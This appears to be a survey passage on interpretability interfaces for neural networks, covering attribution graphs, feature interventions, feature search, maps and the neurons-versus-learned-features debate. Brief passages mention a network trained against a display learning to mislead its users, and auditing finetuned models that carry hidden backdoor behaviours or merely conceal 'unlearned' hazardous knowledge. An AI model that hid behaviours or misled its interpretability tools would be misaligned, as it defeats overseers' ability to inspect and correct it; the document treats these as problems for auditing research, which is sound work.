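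Pointing at a channel changes both the atoms, from channels to positions, and the content, from attributions to activations. A user who doesn't notice the change in content may assume that the brightest area is where the channel contributed most to the label. Olah and colleagues say that a trustworthy interface should not lead users to wrong conclusions about the model. The heatmap meets that standard only if the display makes the change clear.

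### Neuronpedia: from a prompt to an intervention

Neuronpedia is an open-source website for exploring the internals of language models. Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Its developers later turned to SAE features, and in June 2025 they added attribution graphs. The 2018 scheme fits the graph interface well:

| Choice | 2018 comparison interface | Neuronpedia's graph interface |
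|---|---|---|
| Content | Attributions to two classes, then activations | Attributions between features and to likely next tokens |
| Style | Feature visualizations and a heatmap | A graph, example texts and written labels |
| Layers | One | All |
| Atoms | Channels, then positions | One feature at one token, or a supernode |
| Operations | Filter, point at a channel | Prune, select, pin, group, intervene |

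To see how Gemma-2-2B completes the Dallas prompt, a user types the prompt, clicks a button and gets a pruned graph a few seconds later (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The software that generates the graph, circuit-tracer, traces back by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already cover 95% of the probability.

Hanna and colleagues used an interface with four linked panes, which Ameisen and colleagues had introduced, for circuit-tracer's display. One pane shows the whole graph. When the user clicks a node, a second pane shows the nodes that most affected it and those it most affected. A third shows the feature's top-activating texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The last shows the subgraph, a much smaller graph that the user builds by pinning nodes. Neuronpedia's graph page is similar.

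#### Reading a feature's label

Pointing at a node also shows a short label written by a language model. Neuronpedia's older labels relied mainly on the tokens where a feature was most active, which works badly for features that predict the next token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled one such feature "citation numbers", although the token right after the peak was always an "8" in the feature's top examples. The newer method gives the labelling model the tokens that follow each peak and the tokens that the feature promotes, which changed the label to "say 8".

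The new method relies more on lists of tokens than on whole passages. Lin expects it may miss patterns across longer texts, although no such case was known when the method was released. A user can open the examples with one click to check a doubtful label before building a supernode on it.

#### Building and testing a supernode

The user pins the features that seem important and groups those with similar roles into supernodes. In the annotated Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues published, the "Texas" supernode contains six features, all at the token "Dallas" and spread between layers 4 and 20. The "capital" supernode has five, all at the token "capital". The probe-prompting software described in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of this grouping and produces supernodes that Neuronpedia can display.

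Neuronpedia added interventions in August 2025. The user pins at least one node, clicks "Steer", and chooses which features or supernodes to suppress or amplify. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tried this on the Dallas graph. Suppressing "capital" made the model answer "Texas", which is the right state. Suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence", but not proof, that the model uses two steps, one for the state and one for its capital.

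The user can also add a feature that isn't in the graph. Lin searched for a California feature, chose a token position and a strength for it, and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues did a similar swap in code and published the probabilities. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21 only. "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. These settings are extreme because the features are never negative in normal use. The swap is good evidence that the features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute at normal strength.

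Researchers can also keep an intervention active while the model generates text. Given the opening of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, Gemma-2-2B normally continued in Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout generation, the model switched to English and wrote about the Boston Celtics.

Changing a supernode as a unit helps users avoid wrong conclusions. If six features all represent Texas, suppressing only one leaves the other five in place, and the user may conclude that Texas played no part. In circuit-tracer's code, each change is an entry with a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. The link to a saved subgraph records which features belong to which supernode, so software can read all six entries from it.

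### When the levels are not linked

Before circuit-tracer, researchers needed several, often incompatible, libraries for this work. Hanna and colleagues observe that many studies used individual features but few assembled them into circuits and tested them.

Separate tools make mistakes harder to catch. A user who has only a graph must trust the labels on its nodes, while a user who has only a catalogue of features can learn that a feature responds to cities, but not whether it affected the answer to a particular prompt. If interventions run in a third program, the user must copy each feature's layer, number and position into it. If suppressing a supernode then has an unexpected effect, the user has to go back through all three tools to find out whether one of its members was in the wrong group. Checking one level against another takes so much work that users are likely to skip it.

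Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, also complain that tools are fragmented, and they extend the chain back to the training of the features. Their open-source library trains a cross-layer transcoder, collects each feature's top-activating texts, has a language model describe the features, and passes the transcoder to circuit-tracer to compute graphs. A single interface displays the results. It does much the same as Neuronpedia's, but Draye and colleagues wanted one that was simpler and easier for academic researchers to modify.

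In CLT-Forge, users group features into clusters, connect the clusters with edges, and intervene on a whole cluster. For each intervention, circuit-tracer computes the effects in a background job. One published example is a GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'. A user could put the features that respond to "large" in one cluster and those that promote "small" in another, draw an edge between them, and suppress the first cluster to see whether the second weakens. The edge is only a hypothesis until an intervention tests it. The graph's replacement score was 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the influence on the output came through error nodes, which a user cannot sort into meaningful clusters.

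Training was practical for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A transcoder with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers took 17 hours to train on eight H100 GPUs, and compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Draye and colleagues evaluated the transcoders' accuracy and the software's speed, but did not test whether the interface helps people reach better conclusions.

### Attention units in the graph

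The graphs described so far hold the attention weights fixed, so the Dallas graph does not show why the model attended from "is" to "Dallas".

Researchers at OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, deal with this by replacing the attention blocks as well as the MLP blocks. An attention block has several heads that move information between tokens, and one head may do several unrelated jobs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a substitute called Lorsa, which has thousands of much smaller heads. Only a few are active at a time, and each adds information along a single direction, as a transcoder feature does. The small heads included cleaner versions of some known types, such as induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

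A complete replacement model combines Lorsa with transcoders. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia could generate graphs using such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. In these graphs, circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent attention units. Selecting a triangle opens a different panel of examples, which shows the unit's attention pattern for each example.

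For every attention unit, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* also lists the features that made it attend from one token to another. This is possible because the score behind an attention weight is a dot product. Write the vector at the current token as a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, and the vector at the earlier token as a sum with activations $b_j$ and directions $d_j$. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, the score is:

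$$(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features. If a feature at "is" has an activation of 2, a feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 3, and the last part of the term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Summing the terms that involve one feature gives that feature's total contribution. A large contribution doesn't guarantee that the unit attended to "Dallas", because the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

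Another option is to simplify the model's own attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse. Across ten pruned graphs, this version needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

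### Neurons, training examples and weights

In November 2026, Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, neurons. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced the addition of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community. This gives users a second kind of atom alongside learned features. Shone and Dunlap point out that few tools in the field are built on neurons.

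Neurons can also be the nodes of a graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives an example from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, with a prompt that can make the model express distress. The researchers collected neurons downstream of a steering vector, which is a direction added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, then had Claude Haiku keep only those that seemed related to apology and distress. The resulting circuit is easy to interpret, but its neurons share a theme partly because they were selected for it.

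Olah and colleagues suggested training examples as a further layer for their scheme. They built on a method by Koh and Liang that estimates how a network's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. For an example $z$ with training loss $L(z)$, the estimated rate of change in any quantity $f$ is:

$$-\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. If $f$ is the logit for "Labrador retriever", the formula ranks training images by their influence on that label. If $f$ is the activation of a floppy-ear channel, it ranks them by their influence on the channel, and if $f$ is the channel's attribution to the label, by their influence on the link between the channel and the label. By contrast, the example texts in Neuronpedia and CLT-Forge show what activates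 a feature now, not which training examples led the model to learn it.

Olah and colleagues proposed the network's weights as the other layer. They imagined people using a display to give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions, and training the network on that feedback. They also saw a danger that a network trained to look right in the display might learn to mislead its users.

Current tools for examining weights have the more modest aim of reading them. Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a display for a small model of Python code. Most of the model's weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to follow. Positive and negative activations both carry meaning in this model, so the display shows examples of each side by side. One neuron is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted".

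A separate project, Weightpedia, examines individual weights in the same model. Its creators, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many pieces of code, and compare the cases where the change is large with those where it is small. They want to understand each weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters. So far they have published initial visualizations and case studies. Lin and colleagues advise caution about using the display of the code model for research.

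## How users decide what to examine

In the Dallas example, the user had fewer features to choose from because only some were active on the prompt and pruning removed most of those. A user without a particular prompt has far more to choose from. One published set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total. Nobody can read them all, so users rank them, search them, browse a map or have a language model suggest some, and the method they choose determines which features they never see.

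### Ranking features by a classifier's mistakes

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool for text classifiers. It ranks sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by what the model gets right and wrong on the texts that activate them. Their main example is a classifier that labels news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features, eight of them active per token, on one of the classifier's layers.

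A text counts as activating a feature if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens. For each feature, the software builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts these texts by predicted class and true class. The user selects a predicted class $p$ and a true class $t$, and each feature $f$ gets the score

$$\text{score}_f(p,t) = \frac{N_f(p,t)}{N_f}$$

where $N_f$ is the number of texts that activate the feature and $N_f(p,t)$ is the number of those in the selected cell.

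The user can also select "Any", or "Different" to mean every class except the other one selected. Choosing "Sports" as the prediction and "Any" as the true class brings up features associated with Sports predictions. Choosing "Business" and "Different" brings up features associated with articles the model wrongly labels Business, and choosing "Any" and "Different" ranks features by overall error rate.

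Suppose a user wants to know why the classifier mistakes technology articles for business news. They select Business as the prediction and Sci/Tech as the true class, and four features have these (invented) counts:

| Rank | What the feature responds to | Texts that activate it | Sci/Tech texts labelled Business | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clear pattern | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | Takeovers of software companies | 200 | 30 | 15% |
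| 3 | Video game consoles | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| 4 | Share prices | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The takeover feature is a promising lead, since articles about takeovers concern both technology and business. The top-ranked feature is based on two articles and may rank first by chance. The share price feature ranks last, although it was active on more of the misclassified articles than any other feature. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates, so a careful user can discount the top-ranked feature, but ranking by percentage tends to favour rare features.

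The score also does not account for how strongly a feature was active. One feature in the news classifier responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and weakly to international conflict in general. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. All these texts count equally in the confusion matrix, so a feature's score may mostly reflect texts that have little to do with its apparent meaning. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest adding rankings that give more weight to strong activations.

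A high score shows only that a feature and an error tend to occur together. The takeover feature could be active on misclassified articles while some other feature causes the mistakes. To find out, the user would have to suppress the takeover feature and see whether the classifier's answers change.

#### A pilot study with five people

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five PhD students who research interpretability. Each student joined a two-hour video call with a tutorial, practice questions, 30 minutes of free exploration of the news classifier, and an interview.

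The participants generally found the rankings helpful and clear, though they didn't find it obvious how to rank features by error rate. Most wanted to see all the features active on a given text, whereas SAEfarer shows one feature at a time. One wanted to explore features that are often active together, and another wanted to find groups of such features that are associated with the model's errors. Three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them.

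Participants also often asked to read whole articles. SAEfarer shows only a few words around the token where a feature is most active. Some participants found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, but they couldn't tell from a snippet whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. A snippet can also be misleading because words outside it may affect the feature. When a user pastes a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature may respond differently than it did in the full article.

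Some participants doubted that the SAEs were good enough. They had found features they could not interpret or whose behaviour they could not reproduce with their own text. One liked the tool but thought it would "be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues propose trying other dictionary sizes and newer SAE designs, and leaving out the padding tokens that fill up short texts.

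On a standard usability questionnaire, the five participants gave SAEfarer scores from 70 to 90 out of 100, with an average of 79. If the person who gave 90 had given 70, the average would have been 75, so the figure means little. All five were familiar with SAEs, spent half an hour on a model that was not their own, and had no other tool to compare with SAEfarer. The study usefully lists what users want, but it can't show whether the rankings help anyone find the real cause of an error.

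### Scoring neurons against a list of concepts

SAEfarer's ranking starts from the classifier's answers. A user may instead have a concept in mind and want to know which neurons respond to it. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) describes a tool for this. The tool needs a set of inputs, each labelled with every concept present in it, and gives each neuron-concept pair two scores.

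The first, saliency, measures how closely the neuron's activations are associated with the concept. It is the normalized mutual information $\hat I$, which is 0 if the activation says nothing about whether the concept is present and 1 if it settles the question. Unlike a correlation, this also captures associations that don't follow a straight line. The second score, selectivity, is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency over all $C$ concepts on the list. With $a_i$ for the activations of neuron $i$ and $b_j$ for the labels of concept $j$:

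$$\text{saliency}_{ij} = \hat I(a_i, b_j), \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{saliency}_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{saliency}_{ic}}$$

With thousands of neurons and hundreds of concepts, some pairs will score well by chance. The software therefore shuffles the inputs' labels many times and records how high the scores get when activations and concepts are unrelated. By default, it displays only pairs that score significantly higher than these shuffled results at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

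Users can view results for the whole network, selected layers, one neuron or one concept. The network view helps them see whether any neurons are specialized, and the concept view helps them find the best neuron for a concept chosen in advance. The display highlights each neuron-concept pair that no other pair beats on both scores, and marks the pair with the best combination of the two.

Knauer and colleagues tested the tool on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. TabPFN used records from a hospital emergency department to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, for example "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock". Each of TabPFN's 24 layers produces a vector of 192 numbers for the outcome being predicted, and Knauer and colleagues treated these 4,608 numbers as the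 neurons, rather than using MLP neurons.

Less than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. One neuron in the first layer responded to disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance but much less to volume depletion, a closely related diagnosis. Another, near the end of the network, responded to circulatory disease in general. A faster method, which looks for a few neurons that together predict a concept, missed the most selective neuron-concept pairs. This supports scoring every pair when there are few enough for that to be practical.

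Selectivity depends heavily on how many concepts are on the list. The study used 24 broad concepts and 354 of the most detailed ones. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.12 for one concept and 0.02 for every other. On a list of 24, its selectivity is 0.12 / (0.12 + 23 × 0.02), or 0.21. On a list of 354, the selectivity for the same neuron falls to 0.02. The real scores formed two clusters for this reason, with the broad concepts appearing more selective. A user who compares scores across lists could wrongly conclude that the network's neurons are more selective for broad concepts, when the difference comes from the formula.

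The list of diagnoses also limits what a neuron can appear to mean. A neuron that responds to a patient's age could look like a heart failure neuron, because heart failure is more common among older people and the list has no entry for age.

### Searching written descriptions

Few users have a labelled dataset for every concept that interests them, but most catalogues of features include written descriptions. Neuronpedia users can search these descriptions by meaning. The software turns the query and each description into vectors, then looks for descriptions with a high cosine similarity to the query. A search for "sadness" could therefore find a feature described as "expressions of grief".

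A search of this kind can only find what the descriptions mention. For example, Shone and Dunlap looked up an automated description of the inputs that activate the Llama neuron that promotes "John". The description does not mention John, so a search for "John" would miss the neuron. A search can also easily miss a neuron's rare uses. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare tornado mode, and a short label may well cover only Colorado.

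Search can also return several features that look equally good when only one has the effect the user wants. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they reversed the sign of its activation. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to promote words related to blue, but the top-activating examples of one of them, and the features it affected later in the network, had no particular connection with blue. A user who tried only the first plausible result and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the colour.

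Together, these problems bias users towards familiar concepts. People search for concepts they already have words for, and the language models that write the feature descriptions also use familiar terms. A feature with no ordinary name is likely to get a vague description and rank low in every search. Repeated use makes this worse, since features that have already been studied tend to get better labels.

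#### Searching by effect

Instead of relying on descriptions, users can search the results of changing every unit. The *Neuron Persona Library* did this for every MLP neuron of Qwen3-8B. It added each neuron's output vector to the residual stream in one run and subtracted it in another, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. About 4% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) named someone or something other than an AI. For example, adding the output vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 made the model answer that it was a smallpox virus.

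Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies and rated how weird and how coherent they were. Users can search the replies, filter them by layer or sort them by weirdness. This helps them find neurons that nobody would have thought to look for, but the added vectors are far outside the normal range. Each starts at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream vector, and the software reduces it only if the reply is incoherent. A neuron that produces a reply about a smallpox virus under these conditions may have nothing to do with viruses in ordinary use.

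The method also covers only one question, and nobody has checked Haiku's labels by hand. Some replies are unstable. When the researchers reran 580 clear personas in three different batch arrangements, 536 reproduced. Sorting by weirdness puts the most surprising results first, and these may include a larger share of accidents than the rest.

### Browsing a map

A map can show users things they had not thought to search for. An early example is Activation Atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues published in 2019. They ran a million images through GoogLeNet and took the activation vector at one position in each. They then arranged the vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones tended to be close together. They divided this layout into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated a feature visualization of each average. Across the resulting map, the visualizations change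 gradually, for example from one kind of animal to another.

The atlas shows what a layer detects across many images, which a user could not learn by examining one photograph at a time. Averaging the vectors in each cell makes this possible but hides rare patterns. If a cell contains two different kinds of vector, its picture shows something in between.

Maps of SAE features usually show each feature as a point, positioned according to the feature's direction. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* shows part of such a map for Claude 3 Sonnet, centred on the idea of inner conflict. Nearby features include ones for hesitation and for competing tradeoffs. A user who has found one relevant feature can look at its neighbours for others that a search would not have found. The user still needs a place to start and won't see features far from it.

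#### A map of chosen concepts

A map of all the features in a large dictionary is too crowded to read. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, in which the user first chooses concepts. The tool searches Neuronpedia's descriptions for each concept and maps only the features whose similarity to it is above 0.5, a threshold the user can change. The paper tests the tool on all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B with two sets of concepts. The first set, compiled by people, has 1,448 concrete things in 53 categories such as food and mammals. The second, compiled with help from a language model, has 1,683 topics from eight academic subjects.

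The tool shows the features in two ways because flat maps distort distances. Four features at right angles to one another are all equally far apart, but a flat surface can fit only three points that are all the same distance apart. UMAP, the usual program for making these maps, therefore has to place some features closer together or further apart than they really are. In one case, it distorted the distance between two features for music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space.

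The second view, called a ball mapper, avoids this by drawing a graph. The software picks some features as centres and draws a ball of a fixed radius around each, so that every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and the software connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. Suppose four features lie along a line at 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the radius is 1. Balls around 0, 2 and 5 cover them all. The first two balls both contain the feature at 1, so the graph connects their nodes, while the third node has no connections. If a ball holds more than five features, the software shrinks the radius and tries again.

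With this view, Yan and colleagues found a node that contained features for sugar, honey and bees, on the border between food and animals. They also followed a path of overlapping balls from computer science to mathematics. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the early layers and more clearly separated in the later ones.

The maps also seemed to show the model's concepts developing from layer to layer. For the set of concrete things, UMAP showed one dense cluster in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more integrated arrangement towards the end. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the model forming broad concepts, then specialized ones, and then combining them. This is weak evidence, because the ball mapper showed many small clusters in the middle layers where UMAP showed two. Each layer also has its own dictionary and descriptions, so some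 of the change could come from which features the search retrieved.

The map shows only the features that a search of the automatic descriptions returns, so faults in the descriptions affect the map. A query for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News. A feature with a poor description is missing from the map altogether, and users have no way to tell. Yan and colleagues name the quality of the descriptions as their main limitation.

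Random samples are a useful check on all these methods, because the features that users notice first in a search or on a map are often the most striking ones. Anthropic's online catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet includes 1,000 randomly selected features from each dictionary. *i am the golden gate bridge* recommends these for judging how interpretable the features are on average.

### Having a model search through graphs

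Language models can look through far more candidates than a person can. Patel and colleagues applied this to attribution graphs. They took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, built a graph for each with Gemma-2-2B, and used their automatic pipeline to group the features into supernodes. Annotating all the graphs would have cost around $50. GPT-5.4 then rated every annotated graph, and the researchers read the ten it selected and found two of them interesting.

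The first came from the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the sentence does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was already planning to mention a river. A simpler explanation is that highways often follow rivers and "North Fork" is a common river name, so the river features could help predict "Fork" without any plan for the words after it. A first test would be to suppress these features and check whether the model still goes on to name a river.

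The second sentence was about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best", and the model completed it with "Animated". The other likely continuations were also award categories, and the graph had a supernode for each. The model seems to have promoted several plausible answers in parallel.

#### What the filters removed

Patel and colleagues filtered out all but a few percent of candidate sentences before GPT-5.4 saw a graph. They kept a sentence only if the model's top prediction was the word that came next in Wikipedia, with a probability of at most 80%. They also left out cases where the next word was an article, a punctuation mark or another word with little content. These filters save time on dull graphs, but they also prevent the search from showing why the model makes a mistake, why it is very sure of an answer or how it handles grammar.

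GPT-5.4 rated the graphs from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- a hidden intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt
- several answers or routes in competition
- concepts more abstract than the words in the prompt
- a mechanism that an informed person would not expect
- any other interesting structure

The instructions illustrate most of these criteria with findings from earlier research, including the Dallas prompt and the parallel routes in addition. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it also steers the search towards more examples of what researchers already know about. The last two criteria allow for surprises, but only among the supernodes that the pipeline produced. The pipeline discards features for grammar and sentence structure, so a graph that was interesting because of those features would have looked empty.

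People read only the ten graphs out of 1,000 that came through, and found two interesting. Nobody knows how many of the 990 rejected graphs they would also have found interesting, so two in 1,000 is not an estimate of how often something interesting happens in the model. Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would give a rough estimate of how many were missed.

### Letting an agent choose neurons

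For a practical task, a user may need only a few neurons, not an explanation of the whole network. Shone and Dunlap tested whether an agent built on Claude could choose these neurons in open-weight models, and also tried a simple similarity search. Both methods use what a neuron adds to the output as well as its description, so they can find a neuron such as the one for "John" even if its description omits the name. Neither needed labelled examples, unlike most methods for detecting or controlling a behaviour.

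The selected neurons came closer to matching trained methods at steering than at detecting harmful text. When the researchers used the neurons' output vectors to push a model towards a behaviour, the vectors worked about as well as directions that other methods learned from data. This suggests that choosing existing neurons well can often replace training for steering. It is weaker evidence that the agent chose the best neurons available, since a neuron can be useful for steering without being the one that normally controls the behaviour.

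An agent that starts from a description of the behaviour will also miss behaviours that nobody has thought of. For finetuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose, Shone and Dunlap therefore started by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They tried this on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours without knowing in advance what to search for.

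Researchers also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped them see how. Comparing a model with its original works only if the auditor has the original. It also draws attention to what further training changed, so a harmful behaviour that was already present in the original would not stand out.

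## Neurons or learned features as the basic unit

Some of these tools rank or map SAE features, while others search neurons, so choosing a tool often means choosing a basic unit. Neurons are part of the model, so finding them requires no training. Learned features come from a second network that only approximates the model, but they may match concepts better than neurons do.

For several years, most researchers preferred learned features. In 2023, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One of them had rated 162 neurons and features from a small one-layer language model, using examples from across each unit's range of activations. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Several groups revisited the question in 2026, and some now argue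 that neurons are good enough to study directly.

The two sides are often talking about different things, because "interpretable" has at least four meanings in this debate:

- sparse: a few units account for most of what the model does on an input
- describable: a short description covers what activates a unit, or what the unit does
- predictable: someone who has only the description can tell when the unit will be active
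- causally useful: changing the unit changes the output in the way the description implies

A unit can have one of these properties and lack the others. "Emotional text" may be a true description of a neuron but too vague to predict its activations. A neuron with a precise description may have no effect on the output. A group of 200 neurons may together control a behaviour even if nobody can describe most of them.

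### Image models: what people recognize

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people recognize neurons or learned directions more easily. They compared 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16, each with a learned counterpart. To find the counterpart, they collected the 300 images that most activated the neuron, used CRAFT to factor the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If the neuron responds to a mixture of patterns, this direction should isolate the most common one.

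The researchers tested each of 481 participants on either neurons or learned directions. They used Borowski's task, with nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

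In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same or related categories to make it harder for participants to find the right image by ruling out the wrong one. The advantage of the learned directions in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9.

The learned directions also became easier to recognize in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend. The directions mattered at least as much to the classifier's output as the neurons, measured by activation times gradient, so participants were not just recognizing attractive patterns that were irrelevant to the output.

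This is good evidence that a learned direction can be clearer than the neuron it came from, but weaker evidence that a whole dictionary is clearer than a whole layer, because participants saw only the most prominent of each set of ten directions. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries learned from a layer's full range of activations still need testing. Participants also did fairly well with the neurons, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

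The choice of unit also affected how the models compared. People found ResNet-50's learned directions easier to recognize than VGG-16's, but there was no significant difference between the two models' neurons. ResNet-50's learned directions were also spread over more neurons, which would explain why examining its neurons one by one makes the model seem less interpretable than it is.

### Facts in language models

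In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a similar case for language models, using published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They silenced the units most active on a fact, such as a person's place of work, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability was lost. They also had GPT-4o-mini predict the units' activations and scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual activations.

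Silencing features from the residual stream removed about 85% of the correct answer's probability, nearly twice as much as silencing neurons. Silencing only the most active feature removed about 60%, roughly three times as much as silencing the most active neuron. The features' average prediction score was about 0.6, around four times the neurons' score.

Part of this advantage comes from Chen and colleagues comparing neurons with features from the residual stream. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so one of its features can combine the work of many neurons. Features from the MLP blocks, which are a fairer match, had a somewhat smaller effect than residual stream features but still a much larger one than neurons. The method of silencing may also have favoured the features. Silencing a feature meant replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction,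 and errors in the reconstruction could lower the answer's probability too.

Another test more directly supports using features as the basic unit. The researchers identified neurons and features associated with five kinds of fact, then varied the share of inputs that contained such facts. The features became more active as the share rose. The neurons were active even when none of the inputs contained those facts, and their average activation changed little as the share increased.

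Chen and colleagues also taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and tried to erase them:

| After erasure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Model no longer answers the private question | about 65% | about 80% |
| Model no longer answers a rephrased version | about 25% | about 70% |
| Model still answers unrelated questions correctly | about 20% | about 70% |

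The features did better on all three measures. However, the neuron method deleted a neuron's whole output vector, while the feature method could delete individual weights, so finer editing may partly explain why the feature method had smaller side effects.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is the set of units that carries out a particular behaviour. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged the belief that a circuit made of neurons has to be much larger than one made of features. They tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using four kinds of sentence opening. The simplest was "The parents", which should be followed by "are". A harder one was "The athlete that the managers", which should be followed by "like" even though the sentence begins with a singular noun.

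They judged each circuit with two measures. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference between two logits. Silencing a unit here means fixing it at its average activation. If $C$ is the circuit, $\bar C$ is everything outside it, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit silenced, the measures are:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

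Suppose the preference is 5 in the full model and 1 with every unit silenced. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look bad partly because they treated each number in the MLP block's output as a unit. The block has already mixed its neurons together by that point, and the output's axes have no special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Choosing the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures.

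The neurons also did well on causal usefulness. On the Dallas prompt, the researchers traced 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of group that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not affect it. In most of 50 similar prompts, the researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital by changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron.

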